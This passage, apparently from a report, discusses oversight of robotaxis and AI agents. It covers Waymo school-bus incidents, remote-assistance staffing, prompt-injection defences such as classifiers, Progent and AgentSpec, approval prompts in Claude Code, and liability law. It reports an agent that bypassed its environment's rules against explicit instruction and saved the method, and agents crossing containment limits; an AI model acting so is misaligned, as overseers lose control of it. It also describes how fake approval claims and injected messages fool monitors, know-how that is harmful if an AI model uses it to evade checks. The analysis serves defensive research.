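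The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks after that. In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation in favour of the query into whether the fix was adequate, which also covers the causes of the later incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if it is caught. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depended on bystanders. The NTSB's final report was likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

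Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pickup and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The company believed that its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). Koopman suggests it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep them away from buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations, but they also drive far more, so this does not refute his estimate. Whatever the ratio, a company that knows its cars break a particular rule can temporarily exclude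 the situations where they break it from the operating domain.

### When an answer may release a safety stop

The Austin car was already stopped, the safest state available, when it sent its question to remote assistance. The answer could only keep it there or let it drive on. Driving on by mistake could have killed a child, whereas staying stopped unnecessarily would have delayed an empty car by about a minute.

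Even a reliable agent may not justify a release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car's cameras give a 90 per cent probability that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases:

- The signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them.
- The signals are off in 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 98 of them.

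Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 are wrong, so a car that always obeyed would pass a loading bus after about 16 per cent of them. If the cameras had given only a 50 per cent probability that the signals were active, the share would be 2 per cent. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then by the rule used earlier for alarm thresholds, the car should move only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.1 per cent, so one "No" is not enough in either case.

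The vehicle should therefore reject an answer that contradicts strong evidence from its own sensors, at least when it can safely keep waiting. Waymo says its software rejects unsafe suggestions, and describes this as refusing unsafe paths. A check on paths may not help here, because the lane past a school bus can be clear. The law requires drivers to stop because the bus can hide a child, including from the car's sensors. The NTSB has not published the software's estimate of whether the bus's signals were active, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the car overrode good evidence or had none.

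A vehicle that always follows its sensors gains nothing by consulting a remote agent, and it might wait indefinitely behind an empty bus with a broken stop arm. Designers can avoid both problems by treating the agent's answers differently when the question is whether to stay stopped. A "yes" takes effect immediately, but a "no" releases the vehicle only if the sensor readings are uncertain or support that answer. Otherwise the question goes to a more senior agent, and then to someone who can go to the scene. A second opinion helps only if the second agent has a better view, since two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

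A still image can catch flashing lights between flashes, so the agent needs several seconds of live video. The agent also needs a close view of the lights and stop arms, and the time and place, since a bus stopped at 7:55 on a school morning is probably loading. Showing the agent the software's estimate first would encourage automation bias, so the system should collect the agent's answer before comparing the two.

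The wording of the question could also cause errors. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking two separate questions, each with a "cannot tell" option that keeps the car stopped, would remove the ambiguity. The same caution should apply to any remote command that moves a vehicle after a collision, because someone may be underneath it, as the Cruise case showed.

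### How many agents a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents equals the rate of requests multiplied by the average time each one takes. For example, if a fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour and each takes one minute, the agents have 1,500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 25 of them busy on average.

A control room with exactly 25 agents would fail, because requests arrive unevenly and it could never catch up after a busy spell. Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, shows how much a few extra agents help. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that answering times vary randomly around the average.

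| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 60 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 12 seconds |

Suppose 70 agents are on duty and can answer 4,200 requests an hour. If requests rise to 6,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait about 26 minutes. If requests then fall back to 1,500 an hour, the agents need another 40 minutes to clear the queue. If unfamiliar situations also double the time per answer during the surge, the agents can handle only 2,100 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 3,900 an hour.

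On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion.

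Waymo's account confirms that staffing for average demand offers little protection when one event makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. It does not confirm the numbers in the example, because Waymo did not say how many requests it received or how long they waited. Smith also noticed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so agents may have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every request as separate.

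Waymo responded by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. It had designed the confirmation checks during early deployment, and it now gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively", according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). This helps more than hiring staff for a rare peak, but it removes a check when the streets are unusually dangerous, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars handle dark junctions well without it. Cars should also ask their questions before they enter a junction, because waiting outside it does less harm than stopping in it.

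Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can cope with an earthquake. He and Cummings both want extra permits required for fleets above a certain size. The case for this is strong, because doubling a fleet doubles peak as well as average demand for remote assistance, and a disaster can damage the mobile network while demand is at its peak.

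### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor cannot judge remote assistance from a description of its purpose. The company should provide figures and records on at least six points:

| Subject | What to request |
|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per 1,000 miles by type, the busiest hour on record, and the share of answers that changed the vehicle's plan |
| Response time | The median, the slowest 1 per cent and the longest wait, measured from the vehicle's request to its action |
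| Wrong answers | Errors by type, with those that released a stop counted separately |
| Agents per vehicle | The number on duty at each hour, and the request rate at which a backlog starts to grow |
| Training | Tests on rare cases and local traffic law, and rules on shifts and breaks |
| No answer | Where the vehicle waits, for how long, and what it does next |

Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, but whether that is enough staff depends on how often the vehicles request help. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Motional's training lasts about 60 days. None of the companies published error rates that would show whether these differences matter.

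A company can measure how often its agents answer wrongly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, without letting the replies reach a vehicle. By the rule of three, about 3,000 such tests without an error would support an error rate below one in 1,000. In many of the scenes, the right answer should be to keep the vehicle stopped, because agents who almost always release vehicles may start doing so out of habit.

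The assessor should also watch a drill in which a simulated fleet sends all its requests at once, half the agents leave their desks, and the network then fails. The vehicles should stop or get out of traffic without help, and fire engines should still be able to get past them.

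## Limiting software agents and asking users for approval

A language model connected to tools, which developers call an agent, can send emails, run commands and move money. In some ways, it is easier to control than a self-driving vehicle. Each action is a separate tool call with a name and arguments, such as transfer(to, amount), so software can check it before it runs. Refusing a call is also simpler than stopping a vehicle. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blocked software action has no physical effects, whereas a robot that stops midway still has a position, contact forces and people nearby.

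In other ways, an agent is harder to control. Engineers calculated the van's safe set from its speed and brakes, but no equation describes how close an agent is to leaking a customer's data. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The agent also reads text from strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 invoice that Bob, a plumber, has emailed. An attacker has also emailed the user, instructing the agent to transfer $900 to a different account. The agent's makers can try to stop the second payment with a classifier, a rule on the transfer tool, or limits on the agent's access to the bank.

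### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can use classifiers to check both what it reads and what it does. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one classifier scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. Another compares each potentially risky action with the user's own messages and blocks it if the user did not authorise it. In the payment example, the first might flag the attacker's email, and the second might block the $900 transfer because the user asked only for a payment to Bob.

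The second classifier does not receive the agent's explanations or the tool results, so an attacker's text cannot influence it directly. But it also cannot check where a detail came from. If the attacker forged Bob's invoice and changed only the account number, the $100 payment would still match the request, and the classifier would probably allow it.

Anthropic has good reason to accept this drawback. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a system in which a language model rated the danger of each tool call out of 10, and any call rated 3 or more had to wait for a person's approval. When testers inserted a fake user message, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3.

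Withholding information can also make a check worse. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) puts checks around a small language model that answers questions from documents and calls no tools. When the final check did not receive the documents behind an answer, its accuracy in deciding whether to release or block answers fell from 96.0 to 69.5 per cent. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, giving the classifier more of the session made it worse at catching actions that the user had not authorised. A team therefore has to test which information helps its own classifier.

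### Rules before each tool call

A rule applies the same way every time, however persuasive an attacker's email is. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. One example rule requires the user's approval for any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. A plumber is not family, so the user would have to approve a legitimate payment to the plumber as well as a payment to an attacker. The user would then have to notice which account was wrong.

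Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent they had told to do risky things. The rules flagged 333 of the agent's 364 programs, or 91 per cent, excluding two categories in which the agent did not write the requested fault. In one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, they flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. They had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the same test set, so the result is better than it would be on unfamiliar risks. In a separate test on household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the agent completed 54.3 per cent of safe tasks, down from 58.6 per cent without the rules.

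Fixed rules are awkward for an agent that does many different jobs, because a rule loose enough for all of them protects none of them well. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes rules for each task. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request and permits only a search for Bob's email. Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.
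2. After the agent has read the invoice, the model proposes a new rule that permits a $100 transfer to Bob's account.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules only remove permissions, they take effect immediately. This one adds a permission, so it needs approval.
4. If the attacker's email then fools the model into proposing a $900 transfer, the solver finds another added permission, which also needs approval.

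The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if the attacker controls the model that writes the rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while reading planted instructions, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Only 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. When *Bounded Agents* (2026) retested Progent on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of workspace tasks under attack.

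These results are strong, but they cover only the attacks that each benchmark defines. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into rules and reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks from about 45 per cent to zero with two different models. Planted instructions still diverted some payments to people the user already paid, but the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks. A rule that permits payments to any known payee cannot prevent this, so the rule has to tie each payment to the invoice the user asked about.

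Many policies are also difficult to turn into rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in a text file. The paper used a classifier to estimate that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of them, and human annotators' checks suggested that this estimate was too high. For example, a permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it does not inspect the content.

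### Limits in the surrounding system

A rule on the transfer tool covers only payments made with that tool, and an agent that can write and run code might contact the bank directly. To guard against this, the agent's makers can give it a bank credential that works only for listed payees and up to $200 a day, and a network connection that reaches only the bank and the mail server. The bank would then refuse the $900 payment even if every other check had failed.

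Zabolotnii describes an incident in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent then saved the method for later tasks. Network limits also need testing, because in 2026 agents crossed limits that their developers had intended to contain them.

But such limits are crude. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway, separate from the agent's own machine, that allowed payments only to listed payees. In 20 AgentDojo banking cases for each of two models, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 per cent, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Bob's invoice would have the same problem. The gateway had no measurable benefit in this test because both models had already resisted every attack without it. It would have a benefit with a weaker model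 or a better attack.

Anthropic calls isolation safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments even when a classifier reviews the agent's actions. For payments, a spending cap at the bank takes little effort to set up and limits the loss from unforeseen errors, so it is worth having whatever other checks the agent has.

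### What can be guaranteed

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which limits a check before each tool call can guarantee. He uses three examples for an assistant that handles email and payments:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- It never sends any recipient more than a fixed total in one day.
- It sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

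Ray proves a result for agents that resembles Schneider's result for monitors that can only halt a program. A check that must never interfere with permitted behaviour can guarantee a limit only if it can determine, from the actions so far, whether the next action would break the limit. Such a check can guarantee the daily total and the revocation if it monitors every action and has a trustworthy clock. It cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it has to release or refuse each payment before it can determine whether the confirmation will come.

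Ray also shows that when rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can do this if the counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers. A team that wants to check its rules automatically should therefore cap the agent's total spending rather than a balance that refunds can reduce.

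The limit on personal data is different because someone has to judge whether an email contains any. If a language model does this, the guarantee becomes statistical. Ray uses a form of conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from examples of known violations. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the team accepts a 5 per cent risk that the task includes a violation. The judge may then miss at most 0.25 per cent of violations at each step. This holds only if later violations resemble the examples, and an attacker can make sure that they do not. If H is the number of steps, δ the accepted risk and η the most that an attacker's wording can raise the miss rate, the risk is at most

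δ + Hη.

With 20 steps, an η of only 5 percentage points raises this limit from 5 per cent to over 100 per cent, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Ray tested 23 learned judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of which were attackers' goals. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. With a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent of the attackers' goals but blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate instructions. With a permitted rate of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have done so, because the method needs at least 19 violations to support a 5 per cent limit and each calibration set had only 17 or 18. Adding a short claim that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

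He then ran an agent on 949 tasks with no judge and with each of two judges, which he identifies by their size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger one interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a second comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge and five succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so a team has to test a judge with the agent running, because a test on recorded tool calls would miss those five attacks.

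### Adding up risks or requiring every check to pass

An agent usually has several checks, and its makers have to decide how to combine them. Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of conditions that must all hold before an agent may act. If any condition fails or its result is unknown, the agent has to retry, ask a person or stop, however good the other results are.

He compared this strict rule with a weighted score for file changes proposed by a coding agent. The detectors checked for files outside the permitted area, secrets such as passwords, and attempts to disable tests. Their weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refused a change when the total reached 0.6. A software vendor had published these values as an example. No single failed check can bring the total to 0.6, so a change that exposed a password could pass if nothing else was wrong with it.

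| Rule | Wrongly admitted, 63 cases by Zabolotnii | Wrongly admitted, 79 cases written blind |
|---|---|---|
| Score with published values | 56 | 78 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 35 |
| Every check must pass | 0 | 35 |

Once tuned in hindsight, the score made the same decision as the strict rule in every case. Zabolotnii explains this by proving that, if each detector reports only yes or no, the two rules agree whenever the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, because any one failure is then enough to refuse. The danger is letting good results cancel out a bad one, which a strict rule prevents without tuning.

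The zeros in the table are weak evidence of how many dangerous actions the detectors would catch in practice. All the cases were artificial, and Zabolotnii improved the detectors after a first run on his own cases revealed gaps. The blind cases came from another company's AI model, which had not seen the detectors. Of the 35 that the strict rule admitted, two were due to errors in the test setup, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way that the detectors were not meant to cover. That leaves 16 real misses among 62 cases, or 26 per cent. No way of combining the checks could have caught them, because no detector fired. Similarly, if nothing compares the account number on Bob's invoice with the number on his earlier invoices, neither rule will catch a forged invoice.

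### How users respond to approval prompts

AgentSpec and Progent both pass some decisions to the user, so their protection depends partly on how carefully the user reads each prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this does not prove that users are careless. But they reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to one command among hundreds.

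In an experiment for Anthropic, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier that replaces these prompts. Even so, a refusal rate this low means that an approval prompt cannot be the only protection against a serious error.

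Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. The share of turns they interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to a copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Some of the shift to automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves, according to the study. Watching and interrupting works well for edits that the user can reverse, but poorly for payments, because the money may be gone before the user reacts.

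Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, automated review adds oversight where there was none.

### Automated review of routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit its own project freely, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so having them review every command as well would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

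The classifier also interrupts less often. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The agent usually finds another way to continue after a block, but the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The main risk is that the classifier allows an action that a careful person would refuse. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

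Other evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

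The classifier and the agent it reviews are both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

For routine, reversible work, the evidence favours automated review over constant prompts. Prompts should be rare enough that users read them, and cover actions that are irreversible or outside the original request. For Bob's invoice, the prompt should show the amount, the full account number, where the agent found it and whether the user has paid that account before. The approval should apply only to that payment. Zabolotnii's contract cancels an approval if any of the details change before the agent acts, and makes the agent wait or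 stop if nobody is available to review the action. He wrote 18 scenarios to test the contract, and a version that kept approvals after the details changed made the wrong decision in five of them.

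## Assigning and recording responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for a crash, they may mean who had to perform a task, who answers for it within the organisation, or who is legally liable. A team that does not distinguish between these meanings can leave someone liable for a failure they could not have prevented.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Suppose a company runs 40 driverless vans with one remote agent on duty.

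- The agent has a task, which is to answer the vans' questions.
- The head of operations is accountable for that task. If agents are tired or badly trained, the head of operations has to explain this to the company's directors.
- The company, the van's manufacturer or the agent may be liable, which means that a court can make them pay damages or punish them.

Assigning a task to one person and the liability for it to another is normal. It becomes a problem when the liable person has no means of doing the task. Suppose the agent's contract makes her responsible for the safety of all 40 vans, but she receives images only when a van sends a query. If a van fails to detect a pedestrian, it sends no query, so she is liable for a collision she had no chance to prevent.

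To perform a safety task, a person needs a signal that something is wrong, the competence to interpret it, and the time and authority to act. A team can check these four things for each person named in its hazard analysis. If one is missing, the team should change the design or give the task to someone else.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

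One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, whether or not it had closed, and the operators misread the situation for over two hours. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the information in the control room was misleading.

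More recent cases fit the pattern to different degrees. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. After a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, a headline attributed the event to human error before investigators had determined a cause.

Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so her paper cannot show how often blame is misplaced. Operators also make real mistakes. For example, the Tempe operator was looking away from a road she had agreed to watch. Some blame is reasonable if most trained people with the same information and time would have prevented the harm. Otherwise, punishing the operator leaves the cause in place for the next operator.

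### Green's case against required oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws can create this situation on a large scale. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. He argues that these policies make flawed software look acceptable without making it safer, because the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, such as reliably spotting a program's errors.

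Suppose a benefits office uses a program to flag suspected fraud, and a caseworker has to approve each flag. If the program is unreliable and the caseworker approves nearly everything, innocent people still lose their benefits, but the office can claim that a person made every decision. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

The main reply is that oversight works when the overseer has competence, time and authority. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had the time and authority to act, as did the crew who cut off MCAS the evening before the Lion Air crash, and oversight worked in both cases.

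However, these conditions are not always enough. The drivers who crashed in the Swedish test-track experiments were free to brake, but almost all had expected the car to act.

Green wants to keep oversight but require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. Agencies would then submit this evidence to public review. This requirement answers the reply better than a general argument about whether people can supervise machines. An organisation that relies on an overseer should have to prove that the overseer catches errors. Without that evidence, it should assess the system as if it were unsupervised.

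### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these conditions for systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants and safety components of certain products, such as medical devices. Article 14 sets requirements for the provider, the company that develops the system, and Article 26 sets them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

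If the hospital program that grades eye scans counts as high-risk, its provider has to design it so that the staff who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its grades correctly
- disregard, override or reverse a grade
- stop it in a safe state, with a button or a similar procedure

The provider can build these measures into the program or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the instructions, monitor the program's performance and keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months. According to VDE, a German technical association, the hospital's oversight tasks include suspending the program when a risk or malfunction arises.

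Article 26 does not mention time for oversight. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority and give her 20 seconds per scan. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could object. But neither article sets a minimum time or a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The new dates apply whether or not the technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic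 could therefore keep using an older program for years without these duties, although medical device laws would still apply.

Neither article applies directly to the van. Road vehicles and aircraft belong to a group of products that the EU regulates through their own laws, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds rules under those laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery, such as factory robots, into the same group. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

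### The missing standard

The AI Act sets out aims, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard covers quality management.

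The standard for human oversight is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and accepted comments until 7 October. The draft addresses several gaps in the Act, with clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, how to deal with overloaded overseers, and how to test for automation bias. It also sets requirements for overriding outputs and moving the system to a safe state.

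CEN and CENELEC can speed up delayed AI standards by skipping the final vote if the response to a draft is positive, under an exceptional procedure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then leave the comments for the next edition, so the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these bodies work.

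Until the standard is final, a team can use the draft's topics as a checklist, starting with the reaction time.

### Three legal models for vehicles

Britain and Germany assign duties for automated vehicles in advance. The United States leaves much of the question to courts after a crash.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's task | Take over on request, if someone is in charge on board | Approve or reject manoeuvres and shut the vehicle down | Depends on the system and the state |
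| Who answers for the automated driving | The company authorised for the vehicle | The owner and the manufacturer, each with set duties | No single national rule |
| Who pays an injured person first | Usually the insurer | Usually the owner's insurer | Often whoever settles or loses in court |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person on board the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They lose this immunity if they do not take over within the period allowed after a takeover request. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. If a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and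 it commits an offence if it withholds safety information or provides false safety information.

An earlier British law, from 2018, lets an injured person claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

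Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The owner must provide a technical supervisor, who can work remotely and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle cannot continue on its own, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses the situation and decides whether to authorise the manoeuvre. The supervisor must also shut the vehicle down when it signals that this is necessary. The owner is strictly liable for injuries, so the injured person does not have to prove fault, although the law caps the compensation. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

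The British immunity does the most to prevent a moral crumple zone, because it protects a person who uses the system as the law permits. But this protection depends on how well the takeover works, since a user who is slow to respond can become liable at the most difficult moment of the trip. The length of the takeover period therefore matters as much as the immunity.

In the United States, an injured person usually sues under state law. They can argue that the driver was negligent, or that the manufacturer designed the product badly or failed to warn users of a danger. A jury may divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. This lets a court examine what each party did, but nobody knows beforehand how the fault will be divided, and a decision can take years.

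### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

With this Level 2 system, watching the road was McGee's job. He was also pressing the accelerator, which stopped the car from braking by itself. But he testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake for an obstacle. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School reports. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the damages Tesla has to pay:

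- $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate
- $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo
- $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter

Tesla's share of the compensation was a third of about $129 million, and the punitive damages were almost five times that share. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but Tesla had refused their offer to settle for $60 million. Fortune (2025) notes that many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial.

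The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November it was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

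Business groups told the court that the verdict could hold back innovative products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both have an interest in the outcome, and one verdict is too little evidence to show which is right.

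If the verdict stands, a manufacturer cannot assume that telling drivers to pay attention removes its liability. But the percentages express only a jury's judgement of blame. A record is needed to show which party could still have prevented the crash at each moment.

In this case, Tesla said it did not have some of the car's crash data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert hired by the plaintiffs had found evidence in the car's computer that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything. Whatever the explanation, an injured person should not need to have a car's computer examined to find out what happened, so a copy of the record should go to someone other than the company whose conduct is in question.

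### What to record

A useful record lets an investigator who was not there reconstruct what the system did and what the operator could have done. It should contain at least the following:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, monitor and rules | Would an earlier version have acted differently? |
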